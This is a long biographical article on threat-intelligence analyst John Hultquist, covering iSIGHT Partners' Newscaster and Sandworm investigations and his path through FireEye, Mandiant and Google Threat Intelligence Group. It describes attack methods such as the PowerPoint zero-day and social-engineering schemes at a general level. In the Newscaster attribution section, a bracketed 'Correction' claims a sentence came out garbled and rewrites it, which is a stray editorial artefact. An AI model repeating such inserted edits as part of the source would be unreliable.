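# John Hultquist's career: from iSIGHT Partners and Mandiant to Google Threat Intelligence Group

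## Army service, government analysis and the first years at iSIGHT Partners

John Hultquist is chief analyst of Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks government-backed and financially motivated hackers. He is best known for leading the team that found and named Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence hacking unit, in 2014.

Hultquist works in threat intelligence, which involves finding out who is hacking whom, how and why, and telling those at risk. Intelligence agencies do this for governments, and private firms do it for paying clients. He has spent most of his career at one such firm, iSIGHT Partners, and at its successive owners.

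### What a threat intelligence firm sells

In the mid-2010s, when most security companies sold ways to block, detect or respond to intrusions, iSIGHT sold reports about the intruders. Its analysts, who between them read two dozen languages, infiltrated the online markets where criminals planned their schemes and sold each other tools, and wrote up what they saw. Its clients included 280 government agencies as well as banks, retailers, health care companies and oil and gas companies, according to NDTV's *Going Behind Enemy Lines to Get Ahead of Hackers*, a syndicated New York Times feature from September 2015.

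These clients bought intelligence for different reasons. In KBI.Media's *Episode 329 Deep Dive* (2025), a podcast interview, Hultquist recalled that banks and retailers were once the only real buyers of intelligence about criminals, because criminals then concentrated on fraud. A defence manufacturer worries more about cyber espionage, breaking into computers to steal information, usually for a government. He said several states target the average defence company at the same time, and each may send several teams.

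The point of the reports is to help a client decide what to worry about. Hultquist put it this way on the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast in early 2026: everybody has limited resources, and threat intelligence is about spending them on the problems that matter. At the simplest level that can mean blocking one internet address. His larger example was a technology provider that finds APT29, a group of hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, in its network. APT29 has a habit of going through a supplier to reach the supplier's customers, so the provider should assume that all its customers are next and drop whatever else it is doing. The advice can also run the other way. Hultquist used to tell people in meetings that they were "not interesting enough for zero day", a zero-day being a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Attackers tended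 to save those for more valuable targets. (He now thinks this is less true than it was, since Chinese hackers in particular get more use out of each flaw.)

An analyst of Hultquist's kind starts with the people who sent a piece of malicious software, and tries to learn whom they work for and what they are after. A malware engineer starts with the program, and studies what it does on a machine, which servers it contacts and how a defender could spot it. The two jobs overlap, since code is often good evidence of who wrote it, but a defender who studies only the code has little idea of what the same people will try next. Hultquist told KBI.Media that anyone who does security without knowing the adversary is "just building walls and the adversary could have planes".

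At the time, it was unclear whether companies could use threat intelligence to stop hackers. *The Chinese Hackers in the Back Office* (2016), another New York Times article syndicated in Asharq Al-Awsat, described it as "still more art than science".

### Before iSIGHT

Hultquist joined the Army Reserve at 17, through a programme that let teenagers do basic training in the summer before their last year of high school. He told the FBI podcast that he trained at Fort Knox and was back in school the next morning. He later served in Afghanistan and Iraq, and described himself as "bottom rung enlisted".

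Most of the dates for this period come from The Org's *John Hultquist*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts. It lists him as a civil affairs sergeant in the Army Reserve from 1999 to 2010. Civil affairs soldiers deal with civilians and local authorities where the Army operates. That role fits the biographies from his employers and conference hosts, several of which mention counterinsurgency, the fight against an armed rebellion that lives among civilians. None of these biographies confirms the dates or the rank.

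Hultquist still draws on some of his Army experience in his analysis. The Army once sent him to a school to learn how to load his unit's equipment onto trains, and he brought this up on the FBI podcast while discussing hackers who prepare attacks on American infrastructure in case of war. He argued that an attack on the railways would not stop the Army from moving, because somebody would get the trains running again, and that the attacker would be trying to delay it.

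The Org lists Maryville College, a liberal arts college in Tennessee, under Hultquist's education but gives no years, degree or subject. His official biographies don't mention his education.

Hultquist also worked with information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. Companies use these organisations, usually one per industry, such as banking or electricity, to pass warnings about threats to each other and to the government. RSA Conference's *John Hultquist*, a speaker biography from 2017, places this work before he moved into the cyber field. So does *John Hultquist* (2020) from FireEye, the security company that had bought iSIGHT by then. Neither gives the centers' names, the years or his role.

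After that he was a senior intelligence analyst in the US government. A speaker biography from Harvard's Belfer Center, written during his years at FireEye, lists senior analysis posts at the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's agency for intelligence on foreign militaries. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, named the same two agencies when he introduced Hultquist on the FBI podcast. Hultquist didn't correct him, though he himself said only that iSIGHT hired him "out of the government space". The two agencies therefore seem well established, but there is no public record of which came first or how long he spent at each. The Org dates all of his government work to 2006 to 2010, which would overlap with his time in the Army Reserve, but reservists normally have civilian jobs.

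The length of experience given in Hultquist's biographies rose by about 17 years between 2017 and 2025. In February 2017, RSA Conference credited him with "over eight years". By 2025, Warsaw Security Forum's *John Hultquist* gave the figure as "over 25 years", and Google Cloud's *John Hultquist* gives the same number.

The figures differ because they cover different work. The 2017 figure covers cyber espionage and hacktivism (hacking as political protest), which he would have started working on around 2008, when he was probably still in government. The 2025 figure covers "intelligence and special operations" and goes back to about 2000, close to the enlistment date given by The Org. The Army long grouped civil affairs with its special operations forces, which may explain the words "special operations". Both figures are defensible, but the larger one is easy to misread as 25 years of cyber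 espionage work, because the same sentence says he principally covered that subject. Leatherman's "over 20 years" of hunting hackers also looks like a generous rounding, unless Hultquist was already doing cyber work in 2006.

### Starting an espionage desk

iSIGHT was one of the first companies in its field, and it began with criminals. According to Hultquist on the FBI podcast, the firm was monitoring the criminal underground when it hired him to start its work on cyber espionage. The Org dates this to 2010 and makes him director of cyber espionage analysis from then until 2017. The year is plausible, but the title is doubtful for at least part of that time, since press reports from 2014 call him a manager.

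At iSIGHT, Hultquist built what The Cipher Brief calls the "Cyber Espionage reporting line", which gave clients reports on government hackers alongside the firm's existing reports on criminals. His colleague Luke McNamara, of Mandiant, was a cyber espionage analyst at iSIGHT and, according to his biography, tracked hackers from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran who targeted governments and companies. Like Hultquist, McNamara had worked in counterinsurgency, in his case as a contractor, and one of iSIGHT's founders, Mike Susong, had been a special operations officer, according to the Belfer Center. Three people are a small sample, but the firm seems to have been comfortable hiring people who had studied human adversaries before they studied computers.

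The new desk had a harder time finding information than the analysts who tracked criminals. Criminals advertise in forums because they have things to sell, and an analyst with the right languages can watch them there, but spies have no reason to advertise. Hultquist's team therefore gathered what it could from other sources. It used VirusTotal, a website then in its early days where people upload suspicious files for checking, and worked with people whom government hackers regularly attacked, such as dissident groups. These sources mostly showed how an attack arrived, and rarely what the intruder did once inside. Hultquist said on the FBI podcast that he was "stuck" with that limited view for a long time.

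The field was also much smaller. When he started, he told KBI.Media, he could remember just about every major incident.

### Newscaster

In the last week of May 2014, iSIGHT published a 19-page report on an operation it called Newscaster. The case illustrates well how the desk worked, because the hackers used little technology and relied instead on social engineering, tricking people into giving up access or information.

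The operation had been running since at least 2011. The hackers invented people and gave them profiles on Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and Google+. Many were supposedly journalists at a fake news site called NewsOnAir.org. Dark Reading's *Iranian Cyberspies Pose as Journalists Online to Ensnare Their Targets* describes how the site carried real articles from the Associated Press, the BBC and Reuters under the fake journalists' names. Other characters included a recruiter for a defence contractor and a systems administrator for the US Navy, each with more than 500 connections.

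The hackers first befriended a target's contacts, so that their request to the target came from someone with mutual friends. In an interview that week for SC Media's *Iranian spies bait U.S. officials in years-long social engineering scheme*, Hultquist said the effect snowballed until real people on LinkedIn were endorsing the fake ones for their skills. Once a target trusted the new acquaintance, the hackers sent a link to a fake Google, Yahoo or Outlook login page, which captured any password the target entered. In some cases they sent malicious software that could copy files. They mainly targeted American military officers, diplomats, congressional staff and defence contractors, along with people in Israel, and to a lesser extent Britain, Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

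Time reported the headline figure of 2,000 people as about 2,000 US officials. According to SC Media, however, iSIGHT had established only that more than 2,000 people were connected to the fake accounts. Given how the scheme worked, the hackers must have connected with many of them just to reach somebody else. The following month, *Iranian Cyber Espionage*, an analysis from the Israeli research institute INSS, put the number of high-quality targets in the hundreds. iSIGHT did not know how many passwords the hackers had obtained.

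Attribution came next. This means using technical and political evidence to decide who is behind a hacking operation. It involves increasingly difficult questions about which country the hackers are in, which organisation they belong to, and who gives them orders. Evidence that identifies the country may not help identify who gives the orders.

iSIGHT had a decent answer to the first question. Somebody had registered NewsOnAir.org in Tehran. The internet addresses that the hackers used hosted mainly Iranian content. The fake people posted during Tehran working hours and, according to a later summary by the security company Cyware, took lunch breaks, worked half days on Thursdays and rarely worked on Fridays, which is how the Iranian week runs. The authors of the INSS analysis, Gabi Siboni and Sami Kronenfeld, also mention Persian words in the malicious code.

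The schedule seems much stronger evidence than the other clues, because a forger would have had to keep Iranian working hours and weekends for three years. Anyone can put a Tehran address on a registration form, and a foreign service that wanted to frame Iran could have rented servers there or added a few Persian words to its code.

[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The schedule is much stronger evidence, because a forger would have had to keep Iranian hours, weekends included, for three years."]

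In *Inside the 'NEWSCASTER' Cyber Espionage Campaign*, a podcast with Ryan Naraine, Hultquist gave the operation's schedule, choice of targets and complexity as three grounds for suspecting Iranians.

iSIGHT did not identify who gave the orders, so headlines about "Iranian spies" went further than the evidence. The firm wrote that there was "a dearth of information implicating its ultimate sponsor", as quoted in Lever's (2014) report for the AFP news agency, *Iran cyberspies created fake news website, researchers say*. Siboni and Kronenfeld thought the sponsor could have been the Iranian government, a group with ties to it, or private hackers who supported it.

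iSIGHT also had to infer the motive. Citing "our limited knowledge" of the targeting, in a passage that Time quoted, the firm suggested that the stolen information could help Iran develop weapons, monitor American forces and the US alliance with Israel, or negotiate with the United States. This was a reasonable guess from the list of victims, but nobody at iSIGHT had seen the information in use, and according to Cyware the firm did not know what the hackers had done with the passwords.

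Hultquist told SC Media that Iran was starting "a little late with less resources" and making up for it with "creativity, brashness and social engineering". An engineer who looked only at the hackers' malware might have dismissed the operation as second-rate.

iSIGHT was the first to publish, but others had been watching. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a rival security firm, said that his company had tracked the same activity for some time under the name Charming Kitten, as Internet News' *Beware the Newscaster Charming Kitten* (2014) reported. Eight years later another competitor, Recorded Future (2022), still called Newscaster the first major disclosure of Iranian social engineering.

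## The discovery and naming of Sandworm in 2014

Three months after Newscaster, iSIGHT's espionage desk began work on the case that made Hultquist well known. The journalist Andy Greenberg gives the fullest account in his book *Sandworm* (2019). Papers from iSIGHT and its competitors supply the technical details.

### A PowerPoint file from Ukraine

In late August 2014, a team at iSIGHT under Jason Passwaters found a malicious PowerPoint file from Ukraine that hackers were sending out by email. According to ESET (2014), a Slovak security company that had found the same campaign, the email said Ukraine's prime minister had ordered a check on members of parliament for links to the rebels in the east. The attachment was supposedly a list of suspects, and it did show a list of names when opened.

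The file was a slide show, so it started playing as soon as someone opened it. Two of the objects on its slides sat on a remote server, and PowerPoint fetched them without showing the usual warning. One was an installer for malicious software with the file name of an image. The other was a short script of the kind that normally installs device drivers, and it renamed the installer as a program and ran it.

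iSIGHT's analysts in Taiwan and its reverse engineers in Virginia, who take programs apart to see how they work, confirmed that the hackers had a zero-day. The company dated this to 3 September in its announcement, *iSIGHT discovers zero-day vulnerability CVE-2014-4114* (2014). The flaw affected every version of Windows that Microsoft then supported.

Drew Robinson, a senior malware analyst at iSIGHT, called the flaw "extremely easy to recreate" in Dark Reading's *Russian Cyberspies Hit Ukrainian, US Targets With Windows Zero-Day Attack* (2014). That was a good reason to keep it secret until Microsoft had a fix. iSIGHT and Microsoft waited about five weeks, watching for signs that other hackers had started using the flaw, and would have published early if they had found any. The fix and the announcement came out on 14 October.

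### The *Dune* labels

A zero-day suggests that hackers have skill, money or good connections, but it doesn't identify them. Robinson learned more from the program the file installed, which he identified as a variant of BlackEnergy.

BlackEnergy dates from 2007, when Russian-speaking criminals sold it as a kit for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Later versions accepted plug-ins, which various gangs used to send spam or steal banking passwords. So many people had the kit that finding it on a computer did little to identify who had put it there. *BlackEnergy & Quedagh*, a paper from the Finnish security company F-Secure, suggested that spies might like it for this reason.

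Robinson then found that the hackers had left a directory on one of their servers open to the public. It contained instructions in Russian. He also found odd strings in the web addresses that the malware used to contact its servers. They were in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which anyone can reverse. The decoded strings included "arrakis02" and "houseatreides94". Arrakis is the desert planet in Frank Herbert's science fiction novel *Dune*, and House Atreides is the noble family at its centre.

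The labels probably helped the hackers keep track of their operations. A copy of BlackEnergy aimed at a French telecommunications company contained a reference to that company in the same encoding. The Russian security firm Kaspersky found another set of labels in the group's files and guessed, in *New observations on BlackEnergy2 APT activity*, that part of each label stood for a target.

BlackEnergy had many users, so the malware alone could not show iSIGHT that attacks came from the same group, but the labels could. Two gangs were very unlikely to have independently named their attacks after the planets and noble houses of *Dune*, and copying was also unlikely because nobody had yet written about the labels. Hultquist told Wired, in an article that a blog reposted as *Tsk, tsk, Russia. Sandworm?* (2014), that some of the references were very obscure and that the author must have been "a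 big Dune geek".

The labels let the team treat attacks that had looked separate as the work of one group. The earliest target on iSIGHT's list was NATO, in December 2013. In May 2014 the hackers targeted people attending GlobSec, a security conference in Bratislava, and in June they targeted a western European government, a Polish energy company and a French telecommunications company.

iSIGHT thought the group had started in about 2009. It published less support for that date than for the rest. The earliest sample that F-Secure could link to the group was from December 2010, and Kaspersky's earliest was from the beginning of that year.

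### The case for Russia

The *Dune* references in the labels linked the attacks to each other but didn't identify the country behind them, since the novel has readers worldwide. iSIGHT blamed Russia because of the language of the instructions, the subjects of the emails and the choice of victims.

The Russian language is the weakest of these clues. BlackEnergy came from the Russian criminal underground, so an ordinary criminal might well have had notes in Russian, and many Ukrainians speak Russian too. The emails are only slightly stronger evidence, because a hacker from any country could have used the war as bait for Ukrainians.

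The victims are much harder to explain away. Besides NATO and the Polish company, they included the Ukrainian government and an American think tank that specialised in Russia. That list fits the Russian government's interests, and it's difficult to imagine a criminal gang with the same ones. But this reasoning is only about who would benefit, so it doesn't show whether the hackers were state employees, contractors or patriotic volunteers.

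Kaspersky, writing after the announcement, concluded that it was still unclear whose interests the hackers served. It had seen the group order infected routers to flood an internet address belonging to Russia's own Ministry of Defence, and some of the group's victims were in Russia.

Martijn Grooten of Virus Bulletin, which runs a conference for malware researchers, objected to iSIGHT accusing Russia. In Virus Bulletin's *Windows zero-day used in targeted attacks* (2014), he wrote that iSIGHT probably had a political motive and that the accusation was of little use to anyone trying to detect the malware. He was right about detection, which works the same way whoever the attacker is. But iSIGHT's clients also wanted to know whether they might be attacked next, and for a Polish power company the answer would depend on whether the attacker was a gang of bank thieves or a hostile state.

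iSIGHT did overstate parts of its case. It put NATO first among the targets in a headline about the zero-day, although its own chronology shows that the hackers had used older flaws against NATO. It also wrote that the zero-day "virtually guarantees" that everyone targeted had fallen victim to some degree. That can't follow, because the attack worked only if somebody opened the file.

iSIGHT had better evidence for one victim. Robinson told Dark Reading that the hackers' servers already held detailed information about a Ukrainian government network, which the hackers were trying to get back into. iSIGHT admitted that it didn't know what they had taken. According to The Moscow Times' *Intelligence Firm Says Russian Hackers Target NATO, Ukraine, Others* (2014), the firm inferred from the targets and emails that the hackers wanted information on the Ukraine crisis and on diplomatic, energy and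 telecommunications matters.

### Choosing the name

Hultquist directed the people who found the file, analysed the flaw and decoded the labels. According to Greenberg, his own contribution was to see that the case needed a memorable name. Most attention at the time was on Chinese hackers, and he worried that a Russian campaign would pass unnoticed.

Robinson suggested "Bene Gesserit", after a secretive sisterhood in *Dune*. Hultquist, who hadn't read the book, rejected that name and chose "Sandworm", after the enormous creatures that live beneath the sands of Arrakis.

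The name Sandworm seems to have caught on, unlike Quedagh, F-Secure's earlier name for the group. In a post about that month's security fixes, the security company Palo Alto Networks put the word "new" in quotation marks when it described the flaw, because ESET had talked about it in September. The company suggested the difference was that ESET hadn't given the flaw a codename like Sandworm.

Publicity also had a drawback. F-Secure's *A Tale of Two Powerpoint Vulnerabilities* (2014), from 24 October, describes other hackers who had taken the original PowerPoint file and swapped in their own malware. Some hadn't changed the hidden details that recorded where the file came from. Microsoft's fix was also incomplete. BlackBerry's *Emerging Threat Alert* (2014) explains that the fix left some routes of attack open, and Microsoft had to issue further advice a week later. iSIGHT had acted responsibly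 by waiting for the fix, but the fix gave only partial protection to people who installed it and none to those who didn't.

### Was iSIGHT first?

Hultquist's biographies credit his team with finding Sandworm and being the first to expose it. ESET has a good competing claim, since it says it reported the flaw to Microsoft on 2 September, one day before the date iSIGHT gives for its own discovery. Microsoft's *Acknowledgments* (2014) thanks both companies.

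On 22 September, ESET (2014) published a post about the BlackEnergy attacks. It counted more than a hundred victims, roughly half in Ukraine and half in Poland, and described several of the emails and documents. It also mentioned specially crafted PowerPoint files but didn't explain the flaw. Greenberg acknowledges in a footnote that ESET had reached similar findings and presented them at a conference that month, but says, not quite accurately, that it hadn't published them online.

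Three days later, Lipovsky and Cherepanov (2014) presented ESET's research in *Back in BlackEnergy*, a talk at the Virus Bulletin conference in Seattle. Lipovsky mentioned a PowerPoint flaw that ESET had reported to Microsoft, and later confirmed to Virus Bulletin that it was the same one. F-Secure published its Quedagh paper on the day of the talk. ESET did not put details of the flaw online until 14 October, which may be what Greenberg had in mind.

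Kaspersky had been suspicious since 2013, when it noticed a BlackEnergy server distributing plug-ins the company had never seen, including one for routers and similar devices. It started collecting the server's files but didn't publish this work until after iSIGHT's announcement.

iSIGHT therefore wasn't the first to report the flaw or to write about the attacks, and F-Secure had already described the hackers as a single group with political targets. iSIGHT's additions were the *Dune* labels, a wider set of victims and a public accusation against Russia. ESET's September post has no labels and blames no country. "Found and named" is a fair description of what Hultquist's team did, as long as it's clear that others found the group independently. "First exposed" is too generous. In its announcement, iSIGHT mentioned F-Secure's paper, which it said covered only a small part of the activity,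 but not ESET.

### From spying to sabotage

The announcement presented Sandworm as a group of spies, but within days Kyle Wilhoit and Jim Gogolinski of the security company Trend Micro found signs that it might be something else. In a blog post that SecurityWeek quoted, they wrote that the hackers were using two file types from CIMPLICITY, a General Electric program. Trend Micro's *Sandworm Zero Day Used to Target CIMPLICITY SCADA Systems* explains that operators use the program to monitor and control industrial equipment.

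A spy might break into such a console to learn how a plant works, but a saboteur would also want that access. On 21 October, iSIGHT added a note to its announcement saying that this was perhaps the most "disconcerting" part of the campaign, and that other researchers had found behaviour it hadn't known about. Later that month ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, warned operators about BlackEnergy. The team had found no attempt to damage or disrupt equipment.

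Kaspersky found that the hackers had destroyed data, though in office networks. One plug-in overwrote hard disks, and the hackers seem to have used it at one organisation once they realised they had been caught. So by the end of 2014 there was public evidence that the group was interested in industrial controls and was willing to destroy data, but nobody had shown that it would combine the two.

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine for several hours after breaking into three power companies. Two weeks later, Hultquist told Reuters that iSIGHT believed Sandworm was responsible, as The Moscow Times (2016) reported. He based this on two pieces of malware, BlackEnergy 3 and a disk-wiping program called KillDisk, and on "sensitive sources".

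Security Affairs' *iSight Partners says the Sandworm APT is involved Ukrainian power outage* quotes a post in which Hultquist explained the reasoning. iSIGHT had obtained a copy of the KillDisk program from the attack. It thought the program was related to malware that hackers had used during Ukraine's elections that October. Ukraine's computer emergency team had already connected that malware to BlackEnergy 3. iSIGHT's sources also said that BlackEnergy 3 had been on at least one of the affected power systems. Each step is reasonable, but the last step from BlackEnergy 3 to Sandworm depended on iSIGHT's belief that this version belonged to one group.

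ESET was more cautious. Cherepanov and Lipovsky (2016), in *BlackEnergy*, confirmed that the malware had been inside Ukrainian energy companies but thought the hackers had used it only to prepare for the attacks. In one case, the hackers took over an operator's computer with Radmin, an ordinary remote-control program, and switched off the power as if they were the operator. Radmin's log showed connections at the time of the outage. Cherepanov and Lipovsky also wrote that they knew little about the people behind the attacks and that several groups probably had BlackEnergy.

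Global Voices quotes Hultquist as saying that Sandworm was a Russian actor whose work matched the state's interests, but that iSIGHT didn't know "whether or not it's freelance". In a passage quoted in CIO's *Russian group suspected to be linked to Ukraine power station cyberattack*, he wrote that the blackout in Ukraine was a milestone, "although a predictable one". By then iSIGHT was describing the group's earlier intrusions into industrial systems as reconnaissance for an attack. That interpretation was available from late October 2014, but the original announcement doesn't include it.

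A second blackout hit Kyiv in December 2016. Hultquist told CyberScoop that Sandworm's tools had reappeared in attacks on Ukrainian political organisations and banks, and that the group seemed to have ties to Russian intelligence. He added that iSIGHT had no evidence connecting the group directly to the outage. A later entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of hacking techniques, *2016 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023), attributes the blackout to Sandworm, which used the Industroyer malware against electricity substations.

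### Unit 74455

In June 2017 the group released NotPetya, a worm, meaning a program that spreads by itself. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its purpose was to destroy data. The hackers aimed it at Ukraine and timed it for the country's Constitution Day, and it spread around the world. Grooten had remarked in 2014 that, despite the name, the Sandworm campaign didn't seem to involve any worms.

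In October 2020 the US government answered the question Hultquist had left open by indicting six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. MITRE ATT&CK's *Sandworm Team* lists the operations in the indictment, which include both blackouts, NotPetya, an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics and the targeting of the 2017 French presidential campaign. An indictment is an accusation, but other governments have also attributed the group to Unit 74455.

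Mandiant, which employed Hultquist, published its own long study in April 2024, though he isn't among the listed authors. *APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit that spies, sabotages and runs information operations, which are covert campaigns to influence opinion. It attributes to the unit nearly all the disruptive and destructive cyber operations against Ukraine over the previous decade. In October 2022, for example, the unit disrupted a Ukrainian power distributor while Russia was bombing the electricity grid. Mandiant believes the unit coordinated the timing of some operations with the rest of the Russian military.

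The main judgements of 2014, that the attacks belonged to one group and that the group was Russian, held up well. Even the doubtful starting date now looks more plausible, because Roncone and colleagues point to images of the unit's anniversary badge, which date its formation to 2009. They also found that the unit still prefers free or criminal tools to its own, partly because these are harder to trace back to it. That fits F-Secure's explanation for the group's use of BlackEnergy.

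iSIGHT's mistake was about what the group was for. It had a Polish energy company on its list of victims and took this as a sign of interest in energy secrets. It didn't foresee blackouts, and nothing in its announcement points towards an attack on the scale of NotPetya. It also had no way of knowing which Russian agency was involved, and didn't pretend to.

Attributing an attack to Sandworm can still be difficult. In December 2025, hackers damaged control equipment at wind and solar farms in Poland. ESET blamed Sandworm with medium confidence, while Poland's computer emergency team found that the servers used in the attack overlapped heavily with those of a different Russian group.

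## From FireEye to Google

Hultquist joined iSIGHT Partners in about 2010 and has since worked for FireEye, Mandiant and Google. He doesn't seem to have changed jobs to reach any of the last three, because each time the company he worked for was bought or renamed.

### Who bought whom

FireEye became known for selling appliances, machines that companies install to protect their networks. In December 2013 it paid $1 billion for Mandiant, a firm that investigated break-ins. Kevin Mandia, a former Air Force officer, had founded Mandiant in 2004 under another name. Earlier in 2013, Mandiant had published a report that blamed Unit 61398 of the Chinese army for attacks on at least 141 organisations.

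iSIGHT came next. FireEye completed that purchase on 14 January 2016, according to Converge Digest, and announced it six days later. The price was about $200 million in cash. FireEye also promised iSIGHT's former shareholders another $75 million in cash and shares if it sold enough threat intelligence by the middle of 2018, according to the press release in Fierce Sensors' *FireEye Announces Acquisition of Global Threat Intelligence Leader iSIGHT Partners*.

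FireEye needed something new to sell. Fortune (2016) reported that its shares had traded above $80 in early 2014 but were at $14 on the day it announced the acquisition. iSIGHT brought it nearly 350 staff, more than 250 of them intelligence specialists, in 17 countries.

For Hultquist's analysts, the main benefit of joining FireEye was probably access to Mandiant's investigators. At iSIGHT, the analysts had mostly seen how an attack arrived. Mandiant's investigators went in after a break-in and could see what the intruders had done inside. This kind of work proved useful in December 2020, when FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network and discovered that hackers were using software from SolarWinds to get into other organisations, including US government agencies.

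In June 2021 FireEye agreed to sell its products and the FireEye name to the investment firm Symphony Technology Group for $1.2 billion. The investigators and intelligence analysts, including Hultquist, stayed with the company, which renamed itself Mandiant after the firm it had bought in 2013.

Google announced in March 2022 that it would buy Mandiant for $5.4 billion. The US Justice Department looked into whether the deal would harm competition and cleared it in July, and Google completed the purchase on 12 September. Mandiant kept its brand but became part of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and security services to organisations.

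### From manager to chief analyst

Biographies and interviews from the time give the following sequence of titles.

| Date | Company | Title |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | FireEye | Manager, threat intelligence |
| 2020 | FireEye | Senior director, intelligence analysis |
| November 2021 | Mandiant, independent | Vice president of intelligence analysis |
| By August 2023 | Mandiant, owned by Google | Chief analyst |
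| By July 2025 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Chief analyst |

The first title comes from RSA Conference. An undated biography in The Cipher Brief gives "Manager of Analysis", which is probably the same job. FireEye's biography sheet and MIT Technology Review agree on the title for 2020. The earliest dated mention of the vice presidency is in the Coffee Talk with SURGe podcast episode *2021-NOV-12 CYBERWARCON Interview with John Hultquist* (2023). He kept that title for a while after Google took over. When the same podcast interviewed him again in *The Interview Series featuring John Hultquist* (2023) that November, he was chief analyst at Mandiant Intelligence.

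Later summaries merge these stages of his career. The Org lists him at iSIGHT until 2017 and as a vice president at Mandiant from 2017 to 2023. But FireEye had owned iSIGHT since January 2016, and he was still a senior director in 2020, so The Org dates his promotion at least three years too early. SecureWorld, a conference organiser, calls him chief analyst of GTIG in one line and of Mandiant Intelligence in the next. It also says "FireEye/Mandiant" bought iSIGHT, which is true only in that FireEye, the buyer, already owned Mandiant.

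Hultquist's move from manager to chief analyst appears to have changed the kind of work he does. At FireEye, according to the Belfer Center, he led the team that created the intelligence products clients read, a job that requires deciding what analysts work on and whether their conclusions are ready to send out. Google Cloud's current biography credits his team with finding Sandworm but doesn't say that he manages a team now. Sandra Joyce, a Google vice president and retired Air Force Reserve officer, leads Google Threat Intelligence, according to Google Cloud's *Sandra Joyce*.

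Judging by his interviews, Hultquist's job as chief analyst is to interpret what many teams have found and explain it to people outside the company. Google may well give him internal duties too. When he tells a reporter that "we've seen" something, it was probably a colleague who saw it.

### How Google put GTIG together

Google already had the Threat Analysis Group (TAG), which watched for government and criminal hackers on Google's services, mainly to protect Google and its users. GTIG combines TAG with Mandiant's intelligence analysts, who did similar work for paying clients.

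The date Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) was formed is not entirely clear. Watson (2025), in *Google's John Hultquist warns cyber attackers are getting younger & faster*, an interview for the news site SecurityBrief, implies that Google's 2022 purchase of Mandiant created the group, but Google was still using the separate names well after that. The group is easily confused with Google Threat Intelligence, a product Google launched in May 2024. *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence* (Potti and Joyce, 2024) presented the product as a way for customers to use Mandiant's expertise and other Google data in one place.

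Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Hybrid Russian Espionage and Influence Campaign Aims to Compromise Ukrainian Military Recruits*, published on 28 October 2024, described GTIG as consisting of TAG and Mandiant and credited it with a discovery in September. So GTIG was operating about two years after Google bought Mandiant.

Google Threat Intelligence Group says it deals with threats to Google's parent company Alphabet, its users and its customers. These threats include government hackers, zero-days, information operations and serious criminal networks.

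Merging the records took longer still. Mandiant and TAG had each tracked hackers under their own system, with separate names for the same groups, and Google began replacing both systems only in July 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives every group a two-word name. The first word is unique to the group. Google reuses a word from earlier public reporting if there is one, and otherwise picks a word at random and has analysts check it. The second word is a category: RELIC for Russia, CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea and COMET for criminals.

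Hultquist chose the name Sandworm in 2014. His employer officially replaced it with APT44 in one system and FROZENBARENTS in the other, but has now restored it in the name SANDWORM RELIC.

The new names are easier to remember, but they also include a judgement about a group's country of origin. ICE RELIC, the new name for APT29, identifies the group as Russian, which "APT29" did not. Google can still postpone that judgement in doubtful cases, because it gives a cluster of activity an "UNC" number, for "uncategorized", in the early stages of an investigation.

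### What Google can see

Mandiant's investigators can reconstruct in detail how an intruder got in, moved around and took things, but only at the few organisations that noticed a problem and asked for help. They don't see attacks that nobody noticed, or most of those that failed.

Google's data has roughly the opposite strengths. The company sees attacks on a huge number of people, including many attacks that fail. VentureBeat quotes Google describing this visibility as a "vast sensor array" for threats on the internet and in email. But Google usually can't see what a hacker does next on somebody else's network. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If Mandiant finds a malicious web address at one victim, Google may be able to find other people who received it, which can show investigators who else the hackers were after. Hultquist called the combined group a "juggernaut" in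 his interview with Watson.

Google has a third source of evidence because some hackers use its services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, Google's AI model, as well as Mandiant's investigations and the group's own research.

Google can also act on what it finds. It can warn Chrome users away from a malicious site or flag a malicious Android app. iSIGHT could only tell its clients and, as in 2014, contact Microsoft.

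A hacker who avoids Google's services and attacks organisations that don't hire Mandiant may still leave little trace in either set of data. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges in its post on naming that no two organisations see the same things, and that a group Google tracks will therefore rarely match another company's group exactly.

### Conferences and teaching

While at FireEye, Hultquist founded CYBERWARCON, a one-day conference near Washington on what its organisers call "destruction, disruption, and malicious influence" through computers. The first took place in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2018. According to Securelist's *First Annual Cyberwarcon*, topics included misinformation on social media and Russian-speaking hackers in the US electrical grid, and the disinformation scholar Thomas Rid gave the keynote.

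The combination of subjects makes sense for someone who had followed Sandworm. Specialists in industrial equipment and specialists in propaganda don't usually attend the same events, but Sandworm, a Russian unit, had done both kinds of work. In the listing in Help Net Security's *CYBERWARCON 2025*, the organisers still say the event is not a hacker conference, an industrial control systems conference or an international policy conference. They say attendees come from the military, government, universities, the media and private companies.

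Hultquist's competitors also came. Securelist is Kaspersky's research site, and ESET, which had its own claim to the 2014 zero-day, sent speakers to discuss GreyEnergy, a group that targets critical systems. WeLiveSecurity (2018), ESET's news site, described a packed room and compared the event favourably with trade shows full of marketing people. This is a speaker's view of a friendly audience, but it suggests the conference was more for sharing findings than selling products.

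SLEUTHCON, his other conference, is about crime. README's *Cybercrime is more of a threat than nation-state hackers* reported that it started as "Brunchcon", an extra day the organisers added after CYBERWARCON. By May 2023 it was a separate event in Arlington under its new name. Forensic Focus' *SLEUTHCON* says it aims to explore "financially motivated threats" and bring defenders together in relaxed surroundings. ThreatConnect, a sponsor, called it a new conference that year, so The Org is misleading when it dates both of Hultquist's conferences "from 2018 onwards".

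The two events separate espionage from crime, as iSIGHT did with its espionage desk and its criminal reporting. According to README's article, crime is the larger and more persistent problem, even though government hackers get more attention.

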